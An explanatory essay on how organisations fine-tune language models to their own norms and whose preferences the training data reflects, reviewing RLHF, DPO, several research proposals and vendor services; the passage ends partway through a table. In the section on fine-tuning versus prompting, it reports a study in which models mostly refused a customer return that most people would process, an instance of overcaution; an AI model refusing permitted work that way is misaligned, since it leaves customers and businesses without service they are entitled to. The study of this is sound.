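# Whose preferences count when an AI model is fine-tuned to an organisation's norms

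## How a model is trained on an organisation's norms

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing AI model's behaviour by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Organisations fine-tune large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, to answer customers, sort documents or advise staff in the organisation's own way. Much of this training relies on human feedback. People write sample answers or judge which of two answers is better, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they favour. The people who could give this feedback often disagree, but the trained model still has to answer customers.

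Suppose an online retailer uses an AI assistant to handle returns, and a customer asks for a refund a few days after the deadline. The assistant can refuse (response A), offer part of the price as credit (B) or refund in full (C). Managers mostly favour A, because the deadline exists to limit costs and exceptions tend to spread. Front-line staff, who have to deal with the angry reply, lean towards B. Customers want C. These groups disagree about what the company should do, though none of them is mistaken about the facts. Training will leave the assistant with one habitual way of handling such requests.

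### Policy, practice and professed values

An organisation's norms are the standards by which it expects its members to act, whether stated in a policy document or understood through daily practice. Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, distinguish these standards from a statistical average of behaviour. For them, a norm is a shared idea of desirable conduct, by which people approve or disapprove of what others do. This distinction matters when training a model on records of past conduct. If staff waived the deadline for seven out of ten late returns last year, that is evidence about the norm, but they may have done so to avoid bad reviews while agreeing among themselves that they shouldn't.

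Written policy is the easiest part to find, and in the refund case it is one line giving a number of days. Practice can depart from that line, and Setman and Kelly (2020) point out that a norm can govern behaviour without anyone writing it down. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, uses the term "pro-customer rule-breaking" for cases where staff bend a rule to help a customer, such as a shop employee accepting a return a few days after a 15-day limit. UBC Magazine's *Employers should allow workers to break the rules — sometimes* describes research in which employees who felt that the rules kept them from giving good service benefited more from breaking them. Whether such an exception is part of the organisation's norms or violates them depends on how colleagues and managers react once they know. If supervisors see the late refunds and let them stand, the working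 norm is something like a few days' grace for a reasonable customer, but if staff have to hide them, the norm is still the written deadline.

Professed values give less guidance than either. More than 80% of the nearly 700 large companies in MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* had published official values. The researcher Donald Sull compared how heavily companies weighted particular values with how well employees thought the company did on them, and MIT Sloan reports that the correlation "hovered around zero". A slogan about putting customers first fits B and C, and can be stretched to fit A. A company that fine-tuned a model on its values statement would be using a poor guide to how its people act.

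### Preference, welfare and norm

Stakeholders are the organisation's owners, managers, employees and customers, and any outsiders its actions affect. If they are asked for "their view" of the late refund, their answers could express a preference, a fact about their welfare or a norm. A preference is what a person would choose, welfare is how well things go for that person, and a norm applies to everyone in a given role, whatever the individual would like. These can each favour a different response from the same support worker. She would prefer to refund in full, since that ends the conversation. She would be better off offering credit, since full refunds count against her in her monthly review. She also knows that the company expects her to refuse.

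Preferences and norms also influence each other. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and to approve of doing so. The support worker may no longer be willing to refuse a refund once she learns that her colleagues all give them. A record that she chose A over C does not show which of these considerations influenced her.

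One stakeholder's preference can also work against another's welfare. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives the example of a business that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The project produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models and is also a clear worked example of the training itself.

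### The training steps

The organisation starts from a general model that a supplier has already trained on vast amounts of text, because that training gives the model its command of language and costs far more than adapting it afterwards. In OpenAI's case, the final fine-tuning run took about a sixtieth of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally. The organisation cannot see what the supplier's training put into the model, and that training also limits what the organisation can change, a drawback that *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) emphasises.

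Fine-tuning usually begins with example answers. Annotators, the people who produce the training data, write the reply they would want to each request in a set, and training adjusts the model to imitate those replies. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 requests at this stage. People exercise judgement in choosing the requests, writing the replies, and telling the writers what a good reply looks like. For the refund assistant, a policy manager could write the examples, and would presumably write A. The company could instead copy replies from its most experienced support staff, which would include B and whatever unwritten exceptions those staff make. Kaltenpoth and Müller describe a data scientist who gathers requirements from several stakeholders and then assembles the data, typically from internal documents or human demonstrations. The data scientist then has a good deal of discretion,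 but may never have handled a return.

An example answer shows the model what to do but not how the alternatives compare. So in the next step the model generates several responses to the same request, and annotators judge which is better. Records of these judgements are called preference data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking down into pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. In the refund case, the data would record that one person preferred B to A, but not that a colleague would have preferred A.

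Managers, support staff, customers or hired outsiders could all make these comparisons, and their answers depend on what the company asks. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that asking annotators "Which best fits company policy?" reminds them that their own authority is limited, whereas asking which output they prefer invites them to decide for themselves. The support worker described above could honestly answer A to the first question and C to the second. Whoever writes the instructions therefore influences every comparison. At OpenAI, the researchers wrote them and also answered the contractors' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

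Nobody can compare every possible reply, so the company uses the preference data to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the annotators' judgements. The reward model gives any response a single score. Responses that annotators preferred tend to score higher, and a wider gap between two scores means a greater chance that an annotator would pick the higher-scoring response. The reward model can then score replies no annotator has seen, such as one to a customer who is two months late or is returning a gift.

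Annotators give no further input at this stage, but the engineers make a large assumption. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. If a manager picks A and a customer picks C, the method treats their choices as two imprecise measurements of the same quantity. It gives A, B and C one score each, and which scores highest depends on how many annotators came from each group and how the procedure counts their votes.

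Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that number to train the assistant. The assistant writes replies to a further set of requests, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's set held 31,000 requests and no human labels. People still choose the requests and how far the assistant may drift from the version that learned from the example answers. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), one reason to limit this drift is that the reward model is accurate only for responses that resemble its training data.

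The limit also affects what happens to disagreement. Halpern and colleagues note that when training pushes hard towards high scores, even a small gap in score between two responses can shift a large amount of probability to the higher-scoring one. If opinion on the late refund was split and B scored slightly above A and C, the assistant may offer part credit almost every time. An engineer normally sets the limit, and probably doesn't think of it as a decision about refunds.

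Direct preference optimisation (DPO), devised by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the model directly on the same comparisons. It is simpler to run because it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a larger correction when the model ranks the two the wrong way round. The single score is still implicit in the model and can be calculated from how much more likely a response has become since training began. Under the same assumptions about annotators, DPO has the same objective as RLHF, and it did at least as well in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters (small by current standards). Annotators' disagreements still enter through the pairs.

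Airbnb has tried this kind of training with its own front-line staff. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot in which 40 support workers saw two draft replies, in random order, while they handled real cases. The workers marked which draft was better and by how much, whether they would use it, and why. The pilot covered more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day for each worker. Airbnb then trained its model on the pairs with ORPO, a method related to DPO that also needs no reward model. Human annotators preferred the new model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%. Customers wrote the messages but did not compare the replies, so the pilot shows that the model moved closer to the judgement of support workers.

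Airbnb staff indicated both which drafts they preferred and which they were ready to send, and the resulting model depended on which of these signals the company used in training. Training on the clearer preferences alone raised the model's helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citations matched those of human staff less well than before. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the drafts that staff had also adopted, the citations matched those of staff better than the original model's had, but helpfulness fell back to 0.718. These differences are small and come from one firm.

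### Fine-tuning compared with a prompt

A company can also put its rules in a prompt, the text that the model receives along with each customer's message, instead of changing the model's parameters. The refund assistant's prompt might state the deadline and tell the assistant to refuse late requests. Managers can read the exact rule in the prompt and change it the same afternoon. After fine-tuning, changing the policy may require new data and another training run, and nobody can find the rule by reading the parameters. A company can use both methods, with the prompt stating the deadline and training shaping how the assistant handles hard cases.

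The main argument for fine-tuning is that written rules cannot cover every case. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested people and models on a case similar to the late refund. A shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the human participants, 72.7% would process the return, while the models mostly refused. Across ten such scenarios, the study measured the average gap between the human refusal rate and the model's. Asking a small OpenAI model to reason step by step narrowed the gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on yes-or-no decisions alone reduced its gap from 42.6 points to 29.3, and fine-tuning on just 50 written explanations per scenario reduced it to 15.9. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the decisions alone worked slightly better than the explanations,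 so the advantage of explanations may not hold for every model.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can move a model towards a group's judgement, and weaker evidence against prompting. All of these models are now old. The prompts asked for ethical or step-by-step reasoning, but none told the model which exceptions the company would accept, which a sensible manager would state first. The participants were members of the American public playing a role, so the 72.7% figure measures what outsiders think a shirt company should do. The company's managers might reasonably hold to another standard. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation sometimes wants strict adherence.

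Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) gave prompting a fairer test. The hedge fund wanted models to sort financial documents as its own investors would. Leading models agreed with the investors about half the time when the prompt only stated the task. When experts wrote the instructions, the best of these models reached 78.2%. A smaller model that Bridgewater had fine-tuned reached 84.7%. The firm's explanation is that a prompt conveys only what an expert can put into words. Outside annotators had often mislabelled the training data, so the firm sent disputed cases to its own investors. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that Bridgewater and its partner, the training company Thinking Machines Lab, both have a commercial interest in the result, and newer models could well close a gap of six or seven points.

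Even taken at face value, the result applies only partly to the refund case. Bridgewater could define the right answer as whatever its investors said. At the company with the late refund, managers, staff and customers each have some claim to be the experts, and the model will learn to copy whichever group's answers it is fine-tuned on.

The choice also depends on what suppliers permit. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and that existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Firms that want to fine-tune are turning to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and adjust. AT&T already runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and fine-tunes them on its own data, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian report that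 draws on the Financial Times. Cloud vendors now sell the training as a service. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* advertises it with the example of a customer-service agent that learns to apply a company's escalation policies.

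## Existing proposals and who supplies the norms in them

Most published methods for tuning a model to an organisation's norms start from a document, such as a code of conduct, and use a second language model to turn it into training data. This is practical for companies because they already own the document, and few want to take staff off their jobs to compare thousands of answers. But most stakeholders then have no part in the training, because whoever wrote the document has already settled or ignored their disagreements.

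The organisation also builds on norms its supplier chose. AI21 gives its Jamba models a default "business code of conduct". According to the Jamba Team's *Jamba-1.5* (2024), the code contains 60 rules about behaviour the models should avoid and draws on AI21's work with standards bodies, think tanks and customers, who are businesses that buy the model. A retailer that dislikes a rule can fine-tune Jamba to its own values, but the shoppers who talk to the retailer's assistant have no obvious part in writing the rules or changing them.

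### Training on a code of conduct

In *Alignment Studio*, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues at IBM (2024) published one of the first full designs for training a model on a company's own rules. They argued that suppliers train their models to avoid harms that everyone recognises, such as hate speech, but can't anticipate what a particular organisation needs. For example, a grocer may want its chatbot never to mention poisonous foods, and a firm that processes complaints may want the model to keep answering when a customer swears at it.

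The running example is a chatbot that answers IBM employees' general questions while following the company's Business Conduct Guidelines, a 46-page document containing 306 policies that IBM can enforce. The method starts from a text that the organisation has "already deliberated upon and adopted", so it does not address who wrote the guidelines or whether staff had a say in them.

The Framers, one of the design's three parts, turn the document into training data. Training directly on the text would teach a model the vocabulary of the guidelines but not how to apply them, so the researchers extracted paragraphs, questions with their answers, and highlighted boxes, and prompted other language models to write many similar examples. They generated 100,000 and kept about 76,000 for training, after removing malformed ones and setting some aside for testing. They also wrote short scenarios by hand,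 in which an employee follows a policy, breaks it, or might be doing either. In one, an employee politely declines to tell a friend about a confidential deal. They then used models to generate more scenarios for every policy.

Rules often depend on facts they don't state. IBM forbids employees to work for a competitor, but a chatbot can apply that rule only if it can identify IBM's competitors. Achintalwar and colleagues propose filling such gaps with a structured map of organisations and their relations, drawn partly from the guidelines and partly from public databases such as Wikidata. This is sensible engineering, but deciding who counts as a competitor is partly a policy decision, and whoever builds the map could end up making it.

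The Instructors carry out the training. In the full design, the organisation could train a separate reward model for each value and weight the values to settle conflicts between them. The system could also infer the weights from the situation. For the demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned IBM's Granite model on sample answers alone, without reward models or weights, so they did not implement the part of the design that deals with conflict.

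The Auditors test the tuned model, first on a small set of prepared cases and then through red-teaming, in which testers write prompts intended to expose failures. The testers see answers from the tuned and untuned models side by side. If both models break a policy, the tuned model needs more or better data. If the untuned model gives the better answer, the training data may be poor or contain conflicting values, so the comparison is useful for a company whose policies conflict.

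Achintalwar and colleagues illustrate the outcome with a few exchanges and give no overall scores. Both versions of the model could look up passages from the guidelines, so any difference should come from the fine-tuning. When an employee asked what inside information about an IBM venture fund they could send to a brother with a start-up, the untuned model recited a definition of inside information. The tuned model answered that they could send none, which is clearly better. Another employee asked how to divide their time between IBM and volunteer work on open-source software. The untuned model warned against letting the volunteering affect their job, and the tuned model told them to consult IBM's guidelines on open source. The researchers count this as an improvement too. The tuned model's answer is closer to policy, but an employee who wanted advice might not find it more helpful.

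The paper presents the method as a way to give communities, rather than model suppliers, a say in what counts as civil behaviour. The demonstration supports only the narrower claim that a company can take some control from its model supplier. IBM's own suppliers, competitors and government contacts appear in the guidelines but had no part in the project. Employees could influence the model by testing it and commenting on its answers, but the guidelines had already set what a correct answer was.

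In *Tuning LLM-Based Advisors for the Common Good*, Mauri, Sargsyan and Damiani (2025) argue that where a society has already turned its collective view into regulation, training should use the regulation and not try to recover that view from individual raters. They give the example of a recruiter who compares two lists of network engineers to help train a model. One list includes a woman whose score contains a diversity bonus. The recruiter has instructions to consider both qualifications and diversity, but may care more about short-term productivity and choose the other list. Adding more raters might not help, since they may share the bias.

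The researchers used DPO to fine-tune two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They trained one on regulations and official recommendations, and the other on "legends", invented success stories about companies that complied. In one legend, a logistics company improves staff retention by 20% after adopting EU-compliant hiring. The two versions averaged between 89% and 93% accuracy on standard language tests that the researchers had rewritten around gender equality at work. The version trained on regulations was better at judging compliance, while the one trained on legends was better at recognising when two texts express the same principle.

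Mauri and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the tests mostly measure whether a model recognises the regulation's position, rather than whether it gives good advice. The legends also have a drawback, because a manager who relies on the model may get advice that compliance benefits a company, based on companies that never existed. The argument is somewhat persuasive for law, which goes through a public process before it binds anyone, but much less so for the late refund, where one manager may have chosen the number of days in the written norm.

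### Preferences written by a model

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the country's public broadcaster, went further and had a model write the preferences as well. *ABC Align* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2024) started from the ABC's news articles, its seven published AI Principles, and staff-reviewed answers from an internal search tool. The principles include accuracy, openness, protecting data and reducing bias.

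For each news article, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo write a difficult question and a reasoned answer. Then they asked it to rewrite the answer twice, once to follow the ABC's principles better and once to go against them. The first rewrite became the preferred response and the second the rejected one. Each request included two staff-reviewed answers as examples of quality. The ABC used the resulting 897 samples to fine-tune two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with ORPO, a method Airbnb also used later.

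At Airbnb, a support worker chose between two drafts. At the ABC, a model wrote one answer to be good and another to be bad, and no person chose between them. This left little room for disagreement about which was better. Editors find it hard to choose when two reasonable answers serve different principles, such as openness and data protection, and this procedure produces such pairs only by accident.

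Seneque and colleagues say that having editorial staff label even a small sample would take considerable resources. They treat the articles as a substitute because journalists wrote them under the ABC's editorial policies. This is reasonable, but not much of the journalists' judgement can have survived. The researchers instructed GPT-4-turbo to extract reasoning problems from each article without referring to it, and they say they made the samples to improve the models' abilities rather than to meet editorial standards.

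The main result was a 23.5% relative improvement for Llama on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models on the same number of samples from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset with no connection to the ABC. UltraFeedback improved Llama's score by 21.8%, so most of that gain had little to do with the broadcaster's norms. The difference was larger for Mistral, which improved by 18.0% with the ABC dataset and 12.3% with UltraFeedback. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the two datasets did about equally well with both models.

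These tests are also distant proxies for the principles. In its accuracy principle, the ABC promises that staff will be accountable for any content they make with AI, which a multiple-choice score cannot measure because it is a rule about people. The bias test uses categories from an American government agency. Seneque and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and planned to develop the ABC's own tests.

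They also tried putting the principles into a prompt for GPT-4-turbo. Its score on the bias test rose by 77.5% relative to a generic prompt, while the custom prompts as a group lowered its truthfulness score by up to 5.6%. The researchers caution against comparing these figures with the fine-tuning results. Even so, an organisation that wanted less biased answers would have had reason to try the prompt first.

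The ABC's first principle is to serve its audiences, but neither they nor the people its journalists report on took part. Staff had some influence, through a handful of reviewed answers. The models in the IBM and ABC projects are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest. The approach, in which a company supplies documents and a model writes the training examples, has lasted better, and Microsoft now sells a version of it.

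### A list of values for any company

IBM and the ABC each used their own documents. In *PROTECT*, Mittal, Nagaralu and Dandapat (2025) instead tried to create a list of values to suit any organisation, along with a dataset of workplace scenarios for training and testing models. All three worked for Microsoft in India. They gave GPT-4 well-known lists of human values from psychology, categories from AI safety datasets, and the settings that companies can configure in Purview, Microsoft's data-protection software. They also asked GPT-4 for values without giving it a list.

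In their prompts, they asked for values for employees "from the company's perspective" and suggested considerations such as innovation, a peaceful workplace and maximising profit. An algorithm grouped similar definitions, and GPT-4 named the groups. This produced 21 values, including integrity, compliance, confidentiality, adaptability and empathy. Several of the definitions refer to security protocols, probably because of the input material.

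The researchers then surveyed people in managerial and leadership roles, but never the employees whose conduct the values describe. They report that 93% of respondents considered all the values important, 93% thought the list complete, and 86% found nothing redundant. They don't give the number of respondents, and a panel of 14 would be enough to produce these percentages. Some managers thought empathy unnecessary, and others wanted to add gratitude or merge adaptability with flexibility. The published list keeps all 21 values.

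GPT-4 made the scenarios by rewriting entries from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers about harmful content, as workplace dilemmas. Each scenario has one response that complies with certain values and one that violates them. In a human resources example, someone emails from an unidentified internal address to ask for an executive's contact details. The compliant response is to refuse to share them without verification, and the violating response is to give the floor of the executive's office and a direct phone number.

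Three models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's Phi-3) labelled the values in each response by majority vote. The researchers dropped scenarios where the models agreed no better than chance, which left 15,000 for training and 3,200 for testing. Such filtering is normal when there is a right answer and the labels are noisy. But if some scenarios were hard because the values conflict, the filter would tend to remove the cases a company most needs to think about.

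Two people checked a sample of 50 scenarios. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their labels for compliant responses agreed with the dataset's at 0.70 and 0.66, but with each other's at only 0.56. The pattern was similar for violations. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the labels are reliable enough to use, which seems fair for a small check. But the two people still differed moderately over which values a response upholds, even in scenarios that had passed the filter.

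The researchers tested how well models could identify the values in a response and tell whether the response complied with them. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o labelled about 92% of values correctly in compliant responses and 91% in violations. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, reached 91% and 90% after fine-tuning. These scores are high partly because they also count every value that a model correctly marks as absent. The compliant response in the example about contact details contains five of the 21 values, so a model that marked all 21 absent would score 76% on it.

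In a second test, fine-tuned models had to write a response that upheld or violated given values. Human judges accepted 84% to 90% of the responses, depending on the model. The paper concludes that models of the time still struggled with the dataset and notes that synthetic scenarios may be less complex than real ones.

PROTECT could help a company check that an assistant won't give out an executive's phone number, but it offers little help with the late refund. Refusing the refund shows compliance and reliability, granting it in full shows empathy and flexibility, and all four values are on the list. A list of values doesn't determine what to do when they conflict, and one written for every company can't include the balance a particular company has struck.

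### Supportive, adversarial and diverse assistants

Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, compare three kinds of assistant that a company might want to give its employees: one that supports the company's stated aims, one that challenges them, and one that presents several points of view. The paper contains arguments but no experiments. The team includes philosophers and staff of Google and Boston Consulting Group, and discloses that these ties could affect how it frames the risks.

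Broestl and colleagues argue that every assistant has a perspective, meaning a tendency to answer in line with certain social, political or ethical views. It comes from the supplier's data and training, so managers who don't choose a perspective get the supplier's. Because people often trust automated advice too readily, that perspective can spread through a firm's emails, plans and decisions with little scrutiny. They also think that managers owe their staff fairness and support, and that colleagues owe each other solidarity and honest feedback, so moral rules at work do more than stop employees acting against their managers' interests. On this view, an assistant should strengthen those relationships as well as prevent misconduct.

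The supportive assistant would learn from the company's own data and guidelines, much like IBM's chatbot. The main objection is that it would suppress dissent. If leadership cares more about speed than about users' safety, the assistant would repeat that priority and make it look reasonable. Employees can question a manager, but they may feel less able to do so when the assistant keeps endorsing the manager's decisions. People with minority views could feel excluded, and the company could find it harder to change.

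Broestl and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the assistant should do more, such as pointing out the risk of burnout when a manager sets a tight deadline and encouraging managers to consider employees' feedback. They also suggest that it best suits established companies with strong ethical governance, but this adds little to their answer. Such companies already have ways for employees to object, so they have the least to fear from a supportive assistant. The danger is greatest at companies whose leaders dislike criticism, and those leaders would presumably be keen to buy such an assistant. Broestl and colleagues themselves warn that firms could choose a strategy to serve an existing agenda.

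An adversarial assistant would learn from cases where the company's values conflict, such as business-ethics case studies, and from examples of constructive criticism. One such example might be a conversation in which somebody questions a product launch on privacy grounds even though it fits the company's goal of moving fast. The assistant could voice a concern that a junior employee was afraid to raise. The risk is that constant challenges would erode trust between colleagues and discourage people from suggesting ideas. Managers could also come to defer to the assistant's objections, and employees could get out of the habit of raising their own.

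Broestl and colleagues reply that an adversarial assistant works within the company's values and questions only how people apply them. At a firm that prizes "brutal honesty", it would not recommend deception, but could ask whether a harsh remark was honest or merely self-serving. This addresses the worry that the assistant would undermine the company, but does less for trust between colleagues, since being told that you have failed to live up to a shared value can hurt more than an ordinary disagreement. They also cite research in which groups did better when one member played devil's advocate. This is relevant, but a person who takes that role in a discussion is quite different from software that does it in everyday work.

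The training data for the diverse assistant would treat the same issue from several legitimate standpoints. A discussion of a product might cover the interests of users, investors, employees and the environment, or apply different ethical theories. The objection is that managers may delay when they face several good arguments, or blame the complexity when things go wrong, and employees may pick the view that suits them. Broestl and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend the diverse assistant for high-stakes decisions where stakeholders' values legitimately differ, but say that it can backfire in a company without an open culture and agreed ways of making decisions. So the company still needs another procedure to decide whose view prevails.

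All three assistants advise staff. In the refund case, a support worker might ask for help with the late request. A supportive assistant would help word a polite refusal, an adversarial one might ask how a refusal fits with putting customers first, and a diverse one would set out what managers, colleagues and the customer each have at stake. The worker would then decide, whereas an assistant that talks to the customer directly has to refuse, offer credit or pay.

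The diverse assistant is the only one of the three whose training data would systematically cover stakeholders' views, but the proposal does not require anyone to consult the stakeholders. A consultant or a language model could write the customer's side of the argument, and the company would then be training on someone else's idea of customers' interests.

### What suppliers offer in late 2026

OpenAI, whose models several of these projects used, is leaving the fine-tuning market. According to its schedule, since July 2026 it has refused new training jobs even from existing customers who have not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

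OpenAI customers who still have access can use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to fine-tune the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI's guide recommends the method for learning "more subjective human preferences", but asks for one "correct" and one "incorrect" response to each prompt. It advises firms to use representative tasks in their data, but gives no such advice about the people whose preferences they use. The customer therefore decides whose preferences to train on, though OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers fail.

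Microsoft has moved in the other direction with Frontier Tuning, announced in June 2026, which adapts its Copilot assistants and other models to a business. Microsoft (2026) lists the consultancies EY and McKinsey, the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb and the education company Pearson among the first customers. Another is the firm of the human-resources analyst Josh Bersin, who has a commercial interest in Frontier Tuning because it can incorporate his own product. In *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026), Bersin explains that an IT or HR team can load the company's policies, hiring guides and pay practices, and that the system can then keep learning from users' feedback.

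The policies and the feedback come from different people. HR writes the rules on pay, and the users who rate the answers are often the employees those rules apply to. If employees keep marking down answers that state an unpopular rule, the feedback will favour a softer version of it, and someone has to decide whether training should follow the feedback. A company could treat the feedback as a sign that the policy needs changing, which puts the employees' judgement first, or as noise to filter out, which puts HR's first.

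Microsoft gives its clearest advice on whose judgement to use for Copilot Tuning, an older product. It says the product trains models on an organisation's own data for particular tasks, such as drafting or checking documents, and that business users and domain experts can guide the training with selected examples. In a separate post, Microsoft describes a method that lets subject-matter experts clean a whole dataset while labelling only a small part of it. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have. An expert on contracts is an obvious person to ask what a good contract looks like, but this expertise does not by itself entitle them to decide how a company should treat its customers.

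Microsoft announced, in a notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that Copilot Tuning through the old templates would stop by 20 August 2026 and that a replacement would reach general release in December. Existing assistants continue to work, but customers cannot transfer their tuning automatically. A company that had trained its norms into one of these assistants may have to repeat the work, including choosing whose examples to use.

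Developers can also train models through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Foundry supports DPO, which Microsoft promotes as a way to match a model to a company's "own style, preferences, or safety requirements". If a company has no examples, Microsoft offers to generate them from the company's uploaded documents, as IBM's researchers did in 2024.

Microsoft recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for rules specific to one organisation, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces major update to model fine-tuning in Azure AI Foundry*. This works like the last step of RLHF, with a grader in place of the reward model. The grader can be a language model, and in April 2026 Microsoft (2026) added three versions of GPT-4.1 as graders. A company can therefore train a model on its rules without a person judging any individual answer. Someone still has to tell the grader what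 to reward, and a developer who writes "follow the refund policy" has thought less about it than the support worker who handles the complaints. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* lists only o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5, both well behind the current generation.

Snowflake's training service for open-weight models trains them on outcomes as well as examples. Snowflake suggests rewarding a customer-service agent for resolving issues, complying with policy, responding quickly and keeping costs down. These aims conflict in the refund case. A full refund resolves the issue at once, while a refusal complies with the policy and costs less. The company has to decide how much each outcome counts, and therefore how much the customer's satisfaction matters relative to its own deadline, perhaps without anyone describing the decision that way.

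The table compares the proposals and the main commercial offers. None of them gives explicit weights to stakeholder groups, although the researchers Foster and Rawski did so in an experiment.

| Proposal | Source of norms | People consulted | Handling of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Studio (Achintalwar and colleagues) | IBM's conduct guidelines | Researchers who wrote the first examples; testers | Weights for each value, planned but absent from the demonstration |
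| Regulations and legends (Mauri and colleagues) | Regulations, or invented stories about compliance | No raters | The regulation takes priority over individual preferences |
| ABC Align (Seneque and colleagues) | The ABC's AI Principles and news articles | Staff who reviewed a few answers | None; a model writes both the preferred and the rejected answer |
| PROTECT (Mittal and colleagues) | Published value lists, Microsoft's policy settings and GPT-4 | Managers, in a survey; two people who checked labels | Majority vote of three models; scenarios with poor agreement dropped |
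| Supportive assistant (Broestl and colleagues) | The company's guidelines and data | Left to the company | Favours the company's stated aims |
| Adversarial assistant (Broestl and colleagues) | The company's values and ethics case studies | Left to the company | Questions how people apply the values |
| Diverse assistant (Broestl and colleagues) | Several stakeholders' standpoints and ethical theories | Left to the company | Sets out the options; the user decides |
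| DPO service (OpenAI) | Pairs of responses from the company | Left to the company | One response marked correct; OpenAI can block the model |
| Frontier Tuning (Josh Bersin) | Company policies and users' feedback | IT or HR staff; users | Left to the company |
| Cortex Training (Snowflake) | Examples of good work and measured outcomes | Left to the company | The company sets how much each outcome counts |

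## Who gives the feedback and what standing their judgements have

Most of these proposals leave the company to decide whom to consult. A retailer that asks its support staff to compare replies must also decide what to do when they favour a reply its managers dislike. It could correct the staff, treat their answer as a reason to reconsider, or accept it because the choice was theirs to make. Coyne argues that these reactions fit three roles for annotators, and that developers rarely say which they intend.

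### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, annotators stand in for the people who design the system. Designers can't judge thousands of replies themselves, so they ask others to judge them as the designers would. A designer who thinks an annotator is wrong can overrule the answer, because the aim is only to reproduce the designer's judgement. At the retailer, the managers who commissioned the assistant would be in the designer's position.

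In the evidence role, annotators know something that the designers don't, so their answers give the designers a reason to change their minds. Coyne separates evidence about facts, such as whether a medical dosage is correct, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether its members would find a phrase offensive. For questions of fact, designers need annotators with relevant knowledge. To learn about a community, they can look for people who judge accurately what its members think, or poll a representative sample of its members.

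In the authority role, annotators' answers count because of who the annotators are, whether or not the answers are likely to be right. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" that settles how the system should behave. In Coyne's view, the group has this standing only if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to be bound by it, if only through the way they set up the role.

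One objection is that the designers still write the questions, pay the annotators and decide how to count the answers. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them to work without interference. This shows that such delegation is possible, but the comparison is weaker for a company because an agency usually has a legal basis, whereas managers could dissolve a panel of support staff as soon as it gave an unwelcome answer. At most companies, the annotators' authority would therefore depend on managers promising to accept the answers before seeing them, and then keeping that promise.

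Answers also need to be checked differently depending on the annotators' role. One common check compares annotators' answers with "gold-standard" answers that the designers wrote, which only makes sense if the annotators' job is to reproduce the designers' views. Another measures how often annotators agree with one another. This suits extension and evidence about facts, where everyone is trying to reach the same answer, but people who represent a varied community may have good reasons to disagree. A company that drops annotators for low agreement has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that their job is not to represent such a community.

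When annotators disagree, Coyne distinguishes recording only the winning answer from recording the share who gave each answer. The winner is usually enough for extension. It can also be enough for facts, since a majority of independent annotators who are each more likely right than wrong will usually be more reliable than any one of them. For community standards, the company needs the shares because they are what it wanted to find out. With authority, the choice depends on what is fair. Coyne takes majority rule as a starting point, because people who lose one vote can expect to win others, but a group that always loses may have a case for extra weight.

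| Role | Whom to choose | Question about the late refund | How to check answers | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the managers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the managers' own answers | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Did the customer miss the deadline?" | Measure agreement between annotators | As error |
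| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "What would most colleagues accept?" | Avoid both of the checks above | As information about the community; keep the shares |
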